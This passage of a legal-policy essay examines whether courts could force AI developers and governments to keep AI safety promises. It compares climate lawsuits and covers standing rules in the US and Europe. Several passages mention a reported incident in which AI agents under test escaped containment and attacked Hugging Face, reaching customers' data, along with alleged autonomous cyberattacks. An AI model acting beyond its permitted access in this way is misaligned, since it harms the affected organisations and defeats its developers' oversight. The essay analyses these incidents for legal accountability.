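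Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, so the Hague District Court could start from a temperature and work back to a percentage cut in emissions. AI researchers have no accepted way to work back from a tolerable risk to the number of tests a developer must run or how strong its filters must be. The appeals court rejected even the 45% figure, which had far more scientific support than any figure for AI. Unless the Dutch Supreme Court disagrees, a judge in The Hague would probably accept that a developer must guard against catastrophe but decline to say how safe its models must be.

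### Would rivals fill the gap?

Shell argues that if it sold less oil and gas, other companies would supply the difference. In 2021 the district court doubted that rivals would replace everything Shell gave up, and thought Shell remained responsible for its own part of the problem in any case. The appeals court accepted a version of Shell's argument as it applies to fuel that Shell merely resells. Milieudefensie says that the Paris court rejected a similar defense from TotalEnergies in June 2026. Milieudefensie also accuses Shell of contradicting itself by claiming both that an order would endanger energy supplies and that other suppliers would step in.

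The dispute over emissions is about how much they would fall. If rivals replace 70 of every 100 tons that Shell gives up, emissions still fall by 30 tons. AI is less simple because the effect of restraining one developer depends on the danger involved.

Accidents during a company's own experiments are the easiest case for ordering precautions. If a court had stopped OpenAI from running its July hacking tests without proper containment, the attack on Hugging Face would not have happened, and no competitor would have carried it out instead. So a developer ordered to contain its own agents has little basis for arguing that rivals would cause the same harm anyway.

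Criminal misuse is harder to prevent with a court order. A gang needs only one capable model with weak filters, so an order against a single company will change little if several developers offer one. But if the restrained company is well ahead of the others, the order protects the public until they catch up. Even a few months' delay would have some value, because hospitals and banks could use the time to repair weaknesses.

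Ordering a developer not to build more powerful models may also fail to reduce the overall risk, because competitors may speed up in response. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five developers has a 2% chance per year of losing control of a model with disastrous results, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 9.6% per year. If a court stops one developer and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 7.8%. But if the other four speed up and the chance for each rises to 2.5%, the overall chance returns to about 9.6%. The result would be worse if the court had stopped the most careful of the five. A claimant is quite likely to target that developer unintentionally, since the developer with the most detailed framework is the easiest to sue for breaking it.

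Because of the same concern, a court that used Anthropic's policy to define the company's duty could hold Anthropic to its own plans but not to the measures it recommends only for the whole industry.

The nonprofits have partly answered the objection by suing five developers together. They argue that competition pushes the companies toward more dangerous systems, which makes the race a reason for a court to intervene. OpenAI has said it wants policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company", and some chief executives have said they would support slowing down, so it would be awkward for those companies to object to a single order covering all five. Such an order might also let the companies slow down together without the legal risk of agreeing to do so themselves. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing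 to slow AI development.

A freeze would leave developers in other countries free to continue. A California judge has no practical power over a laboratory in China, and the Trump administration has resisted large-scale regulation for fear of losing ground to Chinese competitors. This objection would grow stronger the longer a freeze lasted, because foreign developers would eventually overtake the American companies. It is much weaker against an order to secure model weights or contain experimental agents, since a company can do both and still compete.

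## Could citizens hold a government to its AI safety promises?

A court order against one developer leaves its competitors free to carry on, but a government can regulate every developer in its territory. Citizens who want that regulation could sue the state, as climate campaigners have done many times. The campaigners' best results have come from human rights law, which obliges states to protect people from harm, including harm by private companies. In these cases, the government's promises are evidence of how much protection it owes. Citizens could also argue that a promise is legally binding in itself, but this is usually harder.

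### Urgenda

In 2013 Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands to make it cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. A district court ordered a cut of at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. An appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) made the order final.

The judges applied the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life in Article 2 and private and family life in Article 8. Under both articles, a state that knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people must take suitable measures against it. The Supreme Court read "immediate" to mean that the risk directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm is decades away. It also held that the duty covers dangers to the whole population and dangers that may never materialize.

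The Dutch government argued that the country's emissions were too small to matter. The court replied that every country must do "its part", since otherwise each could excuse itself by pointing to the others. It added that any cut leaves more of the world's carbon budget unused, so no reduction is negligible.

The size of the Dutch share was a more delicate question. The court accepted that politicians normally decide this and that judges may set a minimum only in clear-cut cases, but it considered this case clear-cut. In 2007 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had published a scenario for keeping warming below 2°C in which developed countries cut their emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020. Governments then repeatedly endorsed that range at climate conferences. Their resolutions were not binding, but the court held that a non-binding agreement can help define a human rights duty if it expresses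 a very widely supported view.

The government's record also counted against it. Until 2011 it aimed for a 30% cut in emissions by 2020, and a minister had written that 25% to 40% was necessary to stay on a credible path. It then switched to a European Union target of 20% and said it would catch up later. It could not explain why this was responsible, and its own targets toward 2050 implied a 28% cut in 2020.

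The court used the abandoned 30% target as evidence that the government had once accepted the science, and then expected the government to justify doing less. It did not enforce the target itself. It ordered the government to meet only the bottom of the scientists' range and left the choice of measures to the government and parliament. AI claimants could use a broken promise in the same way, provided something besides the promise establishes the minimum level of protection.

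### Neubauer

German claimants won in 2021 with a different argument. Luisa Neubauer and other mostly young people challenged a 2019 statute that required Germany to cut its emissions by 55% by 2030. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the statute was incompatible with fundamental rights only because it lacked sufficient detail about cuts from 2031 onward. The court rejected the other complaints. The think tank Ecologic Institut points out that, for the years up to 2030, the judges found no violation of the state's duty to protect people's lives and health.

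The claimants won because the statute threatened their future freedom. Almost everything people do causes some emissions, and the government's expert advisers had estimated that Germany could emit only another 6.7 billion tons of carbon dioxide from 2020. The statute let the country use up most of that by 2030, after which younger people would have to accept drastic restrictions on how they live. The court described fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", a phrase that International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* identifies as new.

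This argument is hard to transfer to AI. Claimants could say that careless development now will force a later government to impose emergency controls on computing. But the German judges could compare a carbon budget with how fast the country was using it up, and AI risk has no such budget. Another part of the judgment would transfer more easily. The court held that a state's inability to solve climate change alone "does not invalidate the national obligation to take climate action", according to University College Cork's *Neubauer, et al. v. Germany*. A government that blamed its inaction on an international AI race could expect a court to respond the same way.

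### KlimaSeniorinnen

The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, made its first major climate ruling in April 2024, in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*. An association of older Swiss women and four of its members had complained that Switzerland was doing too little about warming, which makes heatwaves deadlier for people their age. The court set separate tests for individuals and associations.

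An individual must be personally and directly affected. She must show that climate change exposes her to significant adverse effects and that she has a pressing need for individual protection because measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. The court called this threshold "especially high", and none of the four women met it. Heatwaves had affected their quality of life, but the court thought they could manage with the protective measures available. One woman had asthma but had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

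An association must be lawfully established, exist to defend the human rights of its members or others affected, and be genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any member would pass the individual test, which is why the association could win although its members' own complaints failed. Sefkow-Werner describes the criteria for associations as mostly formal in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*.

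The judges gave states little discretion over whether to fight climate change and what goals to set, but wide discretion over how to reach them. They expected a state to:

- set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify its remaining emissions;
- set interim targets;
- provide evidence of whether it is meeting them;
- keep the targets up to date;
- act in good time and consistently.

Switzerland had missed its 2020 target of a 20% cut in emissions, averaging a cut of about 11% between 2013 and 2020. It had no carbon budget and no legislated targets for 2025 to 2030. A new climate law obliged the government to propose concrete measures "in good time", but the court had difficulty accepting that this was enough for such an urgent danger. A court might respond similarly if a government answered a legal claim about AI safety by promising a bill.

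### The International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, gave an opinion on states' climate obligations at the request of the General Assembly. The court found, in Setzer and Higham's summary, that governments have legal duties to take stringent measures against emissions, act in line with science and fairness, and regulate private companies. The opinion is not legally binding, but the General Assembly welcomed its findings in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8.

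National judges are already citing the ICJ's climate opinion. In January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled that the Netherlands had violated the rights of people on Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, by doing too little about climate change and failing to protect the island adequately. The government has appealed. Setzer and Higham caution that courts seem to cite such opinions mainly to reinforce reasoning they already had.

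The duty to regulate private companies is the most relevant part for AI. It rests partly on the customary rule that a state must take care to prevent activities in its territory from causing significant environmental harm elsewhere. An escaped AI agent does not cause pollution, but the ICJ stated a broader rule in *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about mines in Albanian waters that killed British sailors. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. That rule would apply to an AI attack launched from one country against hospitals in another, but only the injured state, not its citizens, could bring the claim.

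### Juliana and Pabai

In 2015, 21 young Americans sued the US government in *Juliana v. United States*. They alleged that it had violated the Constitution by promoting fossil fuels for decades despite knowing the danger. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that climate change was injuring some of them and that government policy had probably contributed, but it dismissed the case by two votes to one. The plaintiffs wanted a court-supervised plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, and the majority held that judges had no power to order and oversee so many policy decisions. Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defenses against an approaching asteroid. The case ended in 2025 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

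In the Australian negligence case *Pabai*, Pabai Pabai and Guy Paul Kabai, elders from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, argued that the national government owed islanders a duty of care to set emissions targets based on the best available science. In July 2025 Justice Michael Wigney found that the government had barely considered that science when it set several of its targets. But he held that choosing a target was a matter of high policy to which no duty of care applied.

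Pabai and Kabai proved much of what Urgenda had proved, but lost. Australia has no national human rights charter, so they had to rely on negligence law, whereas the Dutch constitution requires judges to apply the Convention. Setzer and Higham find a similar pattern when climate cases against governments reach a country's highest court. Claimants did comparatively badly in North America, partly because of restrictive standing rules, and very well in South and Southeast Asia, where many constitutions protect the environment. Good evidence about AI risk would likewise be of little use to a claimant if the court had no legal rule to apply to it.

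### Looking for AI's 25%

The European courts had a rule to apply and three things that helped them decide how much a government must do. AI has partial counterparts to two of those three things.

| What the judges used | In the climate cases | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that states accepted in a treaty | The Paris Agreement's limits on warming | The Council of Europe's AI convention |
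| Agreed science that turns the goal into a figure | The IPCC's emissions scenarios and carbon budgets | The International AI Safety Report, which sets no safe level of risk |
| A figure the state itself had accepted | The Dutch 30% and Swiss 20% targets for 2020 | None |

The Council of Europe, the human rights organization that includes the Strasbourg court, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. States that ratify it must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether to ban or pause particular uses of AI. The Strasbourg court can take account of other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so claimants could cite the AI convention there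 even though it gives them no right to complain to a court.

The AI convention has large gaps, however. A state may decide how to address risks from private companies, and it need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is also generally exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents under test reportedly reached customers' data, might come within that exception. The bigger problem for a claimant is that the convention does not define how much risk is too much. The Paris temperature goals were also general, and the European Court of Human Rights warned that they could not be the only test of one country's conduct, but scientists could calculate what emissions would be compatible with them.

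The International AI Safety Report is the closest AI equivalent of the IPCC's reports. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. It would be good evidence that a government knew about a danger, but much weaker evidence of what the government had to do, since it recommends no policies and describes wide disagreement about how likely the worst outcomes are. Governments also did not approve it line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries, so it would be less awkward for them to dispute its findings later.

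No government has published a maximum acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe or a minimum level of protection against one, but ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. If they publish them, a claimant could ask why a state tolerates models that exceed them, much as Urgenda asked why the Dutch government had lowered its target for cutting emissions from 30% to 20%.

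### The duty to control dangerous activities

Claimants may not need a figure if they can show that a state has barely regulated a dangerous activity. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at a rubbish dump in Istanbul buried the shacks below it, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to take obvious precautions, such as installing a system to extract the gas.

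In the KlimaSeniorinnen case, the European Court of Human Rights restated the principle that a state must have rules suited to the particular activity and its level of risk. The rules must govern how the activity is licensed, operated, secured and supervised, and must make it "compulsory for all those concerned to take practical measures" to protect people whose lives the activity might endanger. The state must also enforce the rules and give people the information they need to assess the danger.

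Voluntary commitments are not enough to meet this standard. A government would fall short if its own testers reported that a chatbot on sale in the country could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, and ministers took no further action after the developer promised to improve its filters. The government would know of the danger, as Turkey did, but would have left the precaution to the company. A claimant would not need to say how safe AI must be in general, because the complaint would be that no law requires this developer to address a known problem.

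In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (January 2025), the Strasbourg court considered the toxic waste that criminals had dumped and burned around Naples for decades. It found a violation of the right to life although nobody could be certain how the pollution had affected any particular resident's health. The ruling helps AI claimants because it shows that a state can be held responsible for a danger created by criminals, even when the science is uncertain. But the court refused to let associations bring the complaint, reasoning that its generous approach in *KlimaSeniorinnen* was specific to climate change. AI claimants would probably have to be individuals who could show a real and imminent risk to their own lives. Residents of the polluted towns could do that, but someone who fears that a future model may kill everyone probably could not.

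In its defence, an EU government could cite the AI Act, which already imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models. Any government could argue that AI development is not inherently dangerous in the way a methane-filled dump is, and that governments must weigh AI's benefits. The court also gives states wide discretion over how they meet their duties, even if a claimant would prefer a different way, and does not demand the impossible.

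A further difficulty is that most leading developers are in the United States or China, neither of which is a party to the Convention. A European state can keep a dangerous model off its own market, but that will not stop a criminal abroad from using the model against its hospitals. Dutch judges could say that every ton of avoided emissions helps a little, but a national ban on one model may not reduce the danger from abroad at all. Claimants would therefore do better to ask for protection that works locally, such as secure hospital networks and supervision of domestic laboratories. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would be a more suitable defendant than most.

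Claimants could also ask a court to make the government assess AI risks rather than limit them. In a case about Norwegian oil exploration, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in October 2025 that a state must assess the emissions from burning the oil and gas, in good time and with public participation, according to Setzer and Higham. It found no violation on the facts. A duty to assess would suit AI because judges could enforce it without choosing an acceptable level of risk. But the claimants in Norway could challenge government decisions about oil exploration, and there is no similar decision to challenge where companies need no permission to train or release a model.

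### Has anyone sued a government over AI risk?

No reported case appears to involve citizens asking a court to make a government protect them from catastrophic AI risk. The suit by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners is only against developers.

People have sued governments over AI for other reasons. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the state from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to identify possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated Article 8. The same year, an English appeals court ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. Both cases concerned something the state was doing to the claimants, which is much easier to prove than a failure to control private companies. In the United States, an AI company is challenging the government's decision to designate it a supply chain risk to national security, according to White & Case's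 *AI meets the gavel*. Unlike a citizen suing over AI safety, that company wants less government interference.

### Legitimate expectation

English courts sometimes make a public authority keep a promise that no contract or statute requires it to keep. In the leading case, a health authority moved Pamela Coughlan and several other severely disabled patients to a new home and promised that they could stay there for as long as they chose. Five years later it decided to close the home. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held that the authority could not close it, because breaking the promise would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Lawyers say that someone in Coughlan's position has a "legitimate expectation".

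To be enforceable, the promise must be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications. It also helps if the authority made it to a few people and they relied on it. A summit declaration meets almost none of these criteria. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments addressed the whole world and promised mainly to cooperate and study the risks.

A minister's promise to legislate is more specific but also hard to enforce, because courts leave lawmaking to Parliament. In 2008 the British government was preparing to ratify the Treaty of Lisbon without a referendum. Stuart Wheeler, a businessman, went to court to hold it to an earlier promise of a referendum on a similar treaty, the proposed European constitution. The judges held that the promise did not cover the Treaty of Lisbon. They added that even if it had, a referendum would have required legislation, and a court could not order ministers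 to introduce a bill.

The British government announced in July 2024 that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 it had published no such bill. Even without the *Wheeler* ruling, "seek to" and "appropriate" are the kind of qualifications that defeat a legitimate expectation. Human rights law doesn't help in British courts either, because the Human Rights Act, which lets people rely on the Convention there, expressly excludes a failure to introduce legislation. A claimant could take that complaint to the Strasbourg court, but would need to show a danger to life or private life, not just a broken promise.

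A promise about procedure is easier to enforce. In 2003 the British government said it would hold "the fullest public consultation" before deciding to build new nuclear power stations. In 2006 it backed new stations after a consultation that gave the public too little information. Greenpeace sued, and in 2007 a judge ruled the decision unlawful. The government consulted again and reached the same conclusion. If ministers promised to consult the public before weakening a rule on AI testing, citizens could probably hold them to it, though they could not dictate the result.

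In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Even if English principles applied, they would not prevent its revocation, because a new government may normally change general policy and Biden had given no identifiable group an assurance that the order would last. The order also stated that it created no right enforceable against the United States.

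### When a statute requires a plan

British climate campaigners have had more success enforcing a statute, the Climate Change Act 2008. It requires the government to set a carbon budget for each five-year period, prepare policies that the responsible minister believes will meet those budgets, and report the policies to Parliament.

In 2022 the High Court ruled that the UK government's net zero strategy breached the Climate Change Act. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for one carbon budget, but they had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute, so he could not properly judge whether the plan would work. Parliament had not received the figures either. The government wrote a new plan, which the court ruled unlawful in 2024 because the minister had assumed that every policy would succeed in full when he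 lacked adequate information about the risk that some would not.

Parliament, not the court, had decided how quickly Britain should cut its emissions. The court checked whether the minister had enough information to conclude that the plan would achieve those cuts. A similar AI statute could require ministers to set a maximum tolerable risk, or at least list the dangers to guard against, and to publish a plan they considered adequate. If a plan assumed that every developer would follow its own safety framework, claimants could challenge it much as they challenged the second climate plan.

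No statute obliges a government to keep any of the three AI promises. A summit declaration is not an act of Parliament, and the promised legislation does not yet exist. Biden based the reporting requirement in his order on the Defense Production Act, which allowed the president to demand the information but did not oblige him to. Trump therefore broke no statutory duty when he dropped the requirement.

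British courts have also been unwilling to count ministers' remarks as "government policy" where a statute uses that term. In 2016 two ministers told Parliament that the question was how, not whether, to put the Paris Agreement's net zero goal into law. Campaigners against a third runway at Heathrow airport argued that this was policy the transport minister should have considered. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2020, applying much the same test of clarity as courts use for a legitimate expectation. A minister who says that binding AI rules are only a matter of time has probably not created a policy that a judge would enforce.

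### A promise to the whole world

Under international law, a state can bind itself by a public declaration even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. While the case was pending, the French president and his ministers publicly said that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. The court held that these statements legally bound France, so there was nothing left to decide. For a declaration to be binding, the state must have intended to be bound, and the court narrowly interprets statements that limit a state's freedom.

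Summit declarations on AI do not show that intention. Governments negotiated them jointly as political statements, and they contain little as definite as "no more tests". In 2018, Bolivia argued before the ICJ that looser language had bound Chile, which had repeatedly said it was willing to negotiate over access to the sea. The judges held that those statements did not oblige Chile to negotiate. They also found no general rule of international law that makes a state honor another's legitimate expectations.

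A minister who promises the national parliament a bill is not making a commitment to other countries. Neither is a president who issues an executive order, which instructs federal agencies. Biden's order could be relevant only if the president or a senior minister had separately assured other states that the United States would keep it in force, and had meant that assurance to be legally binding.

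A better candidate is a 2022 statement by Britain, France and the United States, which told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The statement is fairly definite and addressed to other states. But the three governments also described it as consistent with long-standing policy, which suggests that they were explaining their practice rather than accepting a new obligation.

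Citizens could not enforce even a binding declaration at the International Court of Justice, because only states can sue there. A state would need the defendant's consent to the court's jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s.

### What the US Constitution allows

Americans face an obstacle that Europeans do not. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, but left the boy with him. The father then beat the boy so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated the Constitution, because the guarantee of due process limits what government does to people and does not generally oblige it to protect them from each other. An American version of the *Öneryıldız* argument would therefore fail for lack of a duty to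 protect, even if officials knew exactly how dangerous a model was.

Some federal appeals courts recognize an exception when officials themselves create or increase a danger. It might apply if an agency forced a developer to remove a safeguard and somebody died as a result. Promoting the AI industry in general would not be enough, because plaintiffs usually must show that officials deliberately disregarded a known danger to particular people. The Supreme Court has never endorsed the exception, and the young people in *Juliana* unsuccessfully made a similar argument.

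Several US state constitutions protect environmental rights. Montana's guarantees a "clean and healthful environment", and in December 2024 the state's Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed new projects. Such a guarantee could help people challenge an AI data center's emissions, but it would be much harder to apply to what a model does.

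The Constitution also gives citizens no way to restore Biden's executive order. A federal statute governs how agencies make decisions, but it does not cover decisions by the president personally. The Supreme Court applied that statute in 2020 when it blocked the first Trump administration from ending a program for immigrants who had arrived as children, because the responsible department had not properly considered how much people had come to rely on the program. If an agency had turned Biden's reporting requirement into a formal regulation, the agency would have had to give reasons for repealing it, and citizens with standing could have challenged those reasons.

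Congress could give citizens stronger grounds to sue by requiring an agency to decide whether an AI model endangers the public, which no federal statute yet does. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not refuse to regulate greenhouse gases from cars for reasons unconnected with the Clean Air Act. The agency had to decide whether the gases endangered the public, and in 2009 it found that they did. It has since revoked that finding, as Setzer and Higham report, but only through a formal decision that opponents can challenge in court.

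## Who could sue, and how would they get the evidence?

A judge won't hear even a strong claim against an AI developer unless the plaintiff has standing. Standing rules vary between state and federal courts, so a California state judge might hear an advocacy group that a federal judge in the same city would turn away. A plaintiff with standing must then prove what happened inside the company, mostly from records that only the company holds.

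| Plaintiff | Main route | What it can ask for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Consumer protection law, public nuisance, SB 53 | Injunction, penalties, restitution, abatement | Getting the company's records |
| Advocacy group in California | UCL | Injunction | Showing that it lost money or property |
| Injured person or company | Negligence | Damages | Proving causation |
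| Customer | UCL or another consumer law | Refund, injunction | Showing that a safety statement influenced the purchase |
| Competitor | Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false advertising | Injunction, damages, the defendant's profits | Proving lost sales |
| Dutch foundation or association | Collective action | Injunction, damages | Defining whom it represents |
| EU consumer body | Representative action | Injunction, compensation | Showing harm to consumers as a group |

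### State and local officials

Attorneys general can establish standing most easily because they sue for the public and don't have to show an injury of their own. Florida's consumer statute, for example, required the state's Attorney General to determine that suing OpenAI served the public interest.

Officials, unlike private plaintiffs, can also ask for civil penalties under the UCL. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants $2,500 per violation from each OpenAI defendant. District attorneys and the city attorneys of California's largest cities can bring UCL cases too, so San Francisco could sue a developer even if Bonta chose not to, but it could not collect penalties under SB 53.

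### The federal requirement of a concrete injury

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. A plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a ruling must be likely to remedy it.

Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims* that a company's violation of a statute is not enough by itself to let someone sue in federal court. They cite *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses could sue over those flags. By the same reasoning, people can't sue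 a developer in federal court for skipping a promised test unless the omission has harmed them.

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, lost on this point when he asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found his predictions about jobs, tourism, culture and elections too speculative, and emphasized how often he had written that something "could" or "may" happen. Hunt also had not shown that these harms would affect him differently from other residents. He cited his expertise in AI safety, but the judge held that expertise is not a personal stake.

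The judge also agreed with OpenAI that an order against it would not remove the danger, because other companies would go on offering similar systems in Hawaii. That reasoning would affect almost any federal suit against a single developer. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court had accepted that a partial cut in emissions was worth ordering. The judge replied that Congress had expressly authorized that type of challenge. The judge gave Hunt three weeks to file a better complaint and did not decide OpenAI's argument that AI safety is a political question.

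Organizations do little better in federal court. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something it opposes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia has since dismissed a suit by the Sierra Club and three other groups over environmental data tools that federal agencies had removed from their websites, even though the groups had used the tools in their work.

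Congress has let private citizens enforce several pollution statutes and could do the same for an AI safety statute. Plaintiffs would still need to show a concrete injury, and citizen suits may be open to constitutional challenge. In 2000 Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that they raised "difficult and fundamental" questions about the president's power to enforce the law. Richard Lazarus, a Harvard professor of environmental law, says people in the field have been waiting ever since for the Supreme Court to take up the issue (Fortune, 2026).

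### California's rule on lost money or property

Article III does not bind state courts, so a private plaintiff suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) in state court only has to show lost money or property to have standing.

Advocacy groups rarely buy anything from the companies they sue, but *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) gave them another way to qualify as plaintiffs. The association, which represents doctors, objected to the insurer Aetna's alleged practice of punishing doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, including by advising doctors. California's Supreme Court held that this staff time could count as lost money or property, because the association had paid for it and could have used it for something else.

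Under the court's conditions, the organization must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the organization must have spent resources countering the threat. Money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it does not count.

### Do the four nonprofits qualify?

The groups that sued five AI developers on November 12 say they have had to divert resources from other work. They will need to show what they spent, when, and in response to which practice.

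The case can continue if just one of the three plaintiffs qualifies. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn people about advanced AI, so it can easily show a threat to its mission, but a judge may doubt that it diverted resources, since its staff would have worked on AI risk anyway. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online. If its staff dropped that work to respond to escaped AI agents, the diversion is obvious, but the threat to its mission is less direct. Public Citizen probably has the best chance, because it has campaigned on consumer protection since 1971 and can plausibly say that hacking by commercial AI systems threatens the people it serves.

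The groups must also link the spending to each defendant. The opening paragraph of their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC*, describes the attack on Hugging Face and four other incidents, all of which the cited news reports attribute to OpenAI or Anthropic. Staff time spent on those incidents would not obviously give the groups standing against Google, Meta or SpaceX. It would also be weak support for challenging the development of artificial general intelligence, which is a different practice. Records of work the groups did in response to particular announcements by each company would help considerably.

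The defendants may also cite a section of California's Civil Code that lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. The nonprofits can answer that they are suing under the UCL, which has its own standing rule. A judge could still be uneasy about letting them avoid a limit that the legislature put in the nuisance law.

Suing in state court helps the plaintiffs. A defendant based in California generally can't move a case like this to federal court just because the plaintiffs come from elsewhere. If the case did end up there and the judge found no Article III injury, the judge would usually send it back to state court rather than dismiss it.

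### Victims and customers

If an AI agent damages a company's systems, the company has standing to sue in either court system. It can sue for negligence, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking recover certain losses if they total at least $5,000 within a year. But the Act requires intentional access, and OpenAI would argue that none of its employees intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

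Victims may prefer not to sue. In the title of its blog post announcing the July attack, OpenAI said it was partnering with Hugging Face to address the incident, and the two AI companies may value a working relationship more than damages. Smalley reports that OpenAI says it has notified the affected organizations, so the other victims at least know they may have a claim.

Customers can meet the UCL's rule by showing that they bought something they would not otherwise have bought, or paid too much for it. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), California's Supreme Court allowed a suit by people who had bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.", even though the locks worked. A company that paid extra for an AI model because the developer promised outside security tests would be in a similar position. Someone who uses a free chatbot could not meet the rule this way, because they have lost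 no money. Many consumer contracts also require arbitration, but in 2017 the same court refused to enforce a clause that barred a customer from seeking an order to protect the general public, whether in court or in arbitration.

Customers do not always want developers to be more cautious. AI users in Florida and California brought the separate suit over the developers' alleged agreement to slow down, objecting to a public pledge to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A developer could therefore be sued both for moving too fast and for promising to slow down, by different groups of plaintiffs.

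### Competitors

The Lanham Act is mainly a trademark statute, but it also lets businesses sue over false or misleading advertising, as Pizza Hut did against Papa John's. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited these suits to plaintiffs who had suffered harm to their sales or business reputation from the false statements, which rules out consumers and most campaigners. A competitor that wins can get compensation, sometimes the defendant's profits, and a court order against the false claim. In 2020 Congress made these orders easier to get by telling judges to presume that a proven violation causes irreparable harm unless the defendant shows otherwise.

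Suppose two developers compete for a hospital group's business, and one wins after advertising outside security tests that it never commissioned. The loser could sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act and point to the lost contract as evidence of harm. Its engineers may also recognize that the claim is implausible, which a hospital's purchasing department would not. The suit would be harder if the winner had mentioned the tests only in its safety framework, because the Act covers false claims made in commercial advertising or promotion.

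No developer is an obvious plaintiff, because the defendant would demand the developer's own test records and look for broken promises in them. Platkin LLP's clients allege that several developers have been investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. If they are right, each of those developers would have a lot to lose from disclosing its records.

### Collective actions in Europe

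Dutch law lets a foundation or association sue to protect the similar interests of many people, even if it has suffered no loss itself. Since 2020 it has been able to seek damages as well as orders. The group must be nonprofit, properly governed, representative of the people it speaks for, and able to pay for the case, and it must first try to settle. Judges can relax some of these conditions for a group that pursues an ideal and does not ask for damages. The case must also have a close enough connection with the Netherlands.

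In the 2021 Shell case, the Hague District Court applied an earlier version of these rules. It let Milieudefensie and five other groups represent Dutch residents, but held that the interests of the world's population differed too much to combine in one action. It did not let a seventh group, ActionAid, sue, because ActionAid works mainly for people in developing countries. It also excluded the 17,000 individual claimants, because they had no interest separate from that of the groups. An AI safety foundation would therefore do better to claim that a model endangers people in the Netherlands than that it endangers humanity.

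The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 requires every member state to let approved consumer bodies sue businesses that break certain EU laws, including the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and now the AI Act. To get an injunction, the body does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the business was careless. A body suing in another member state must be independent and nonprofit, and must have spent at least 12 months actively protecting consumers. The violation must also harm consumers as a group, or threaten to, and neither a hospital hit by ransomware nor a patient who never used the model is a consumer.

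### Evidence that outsiders can see

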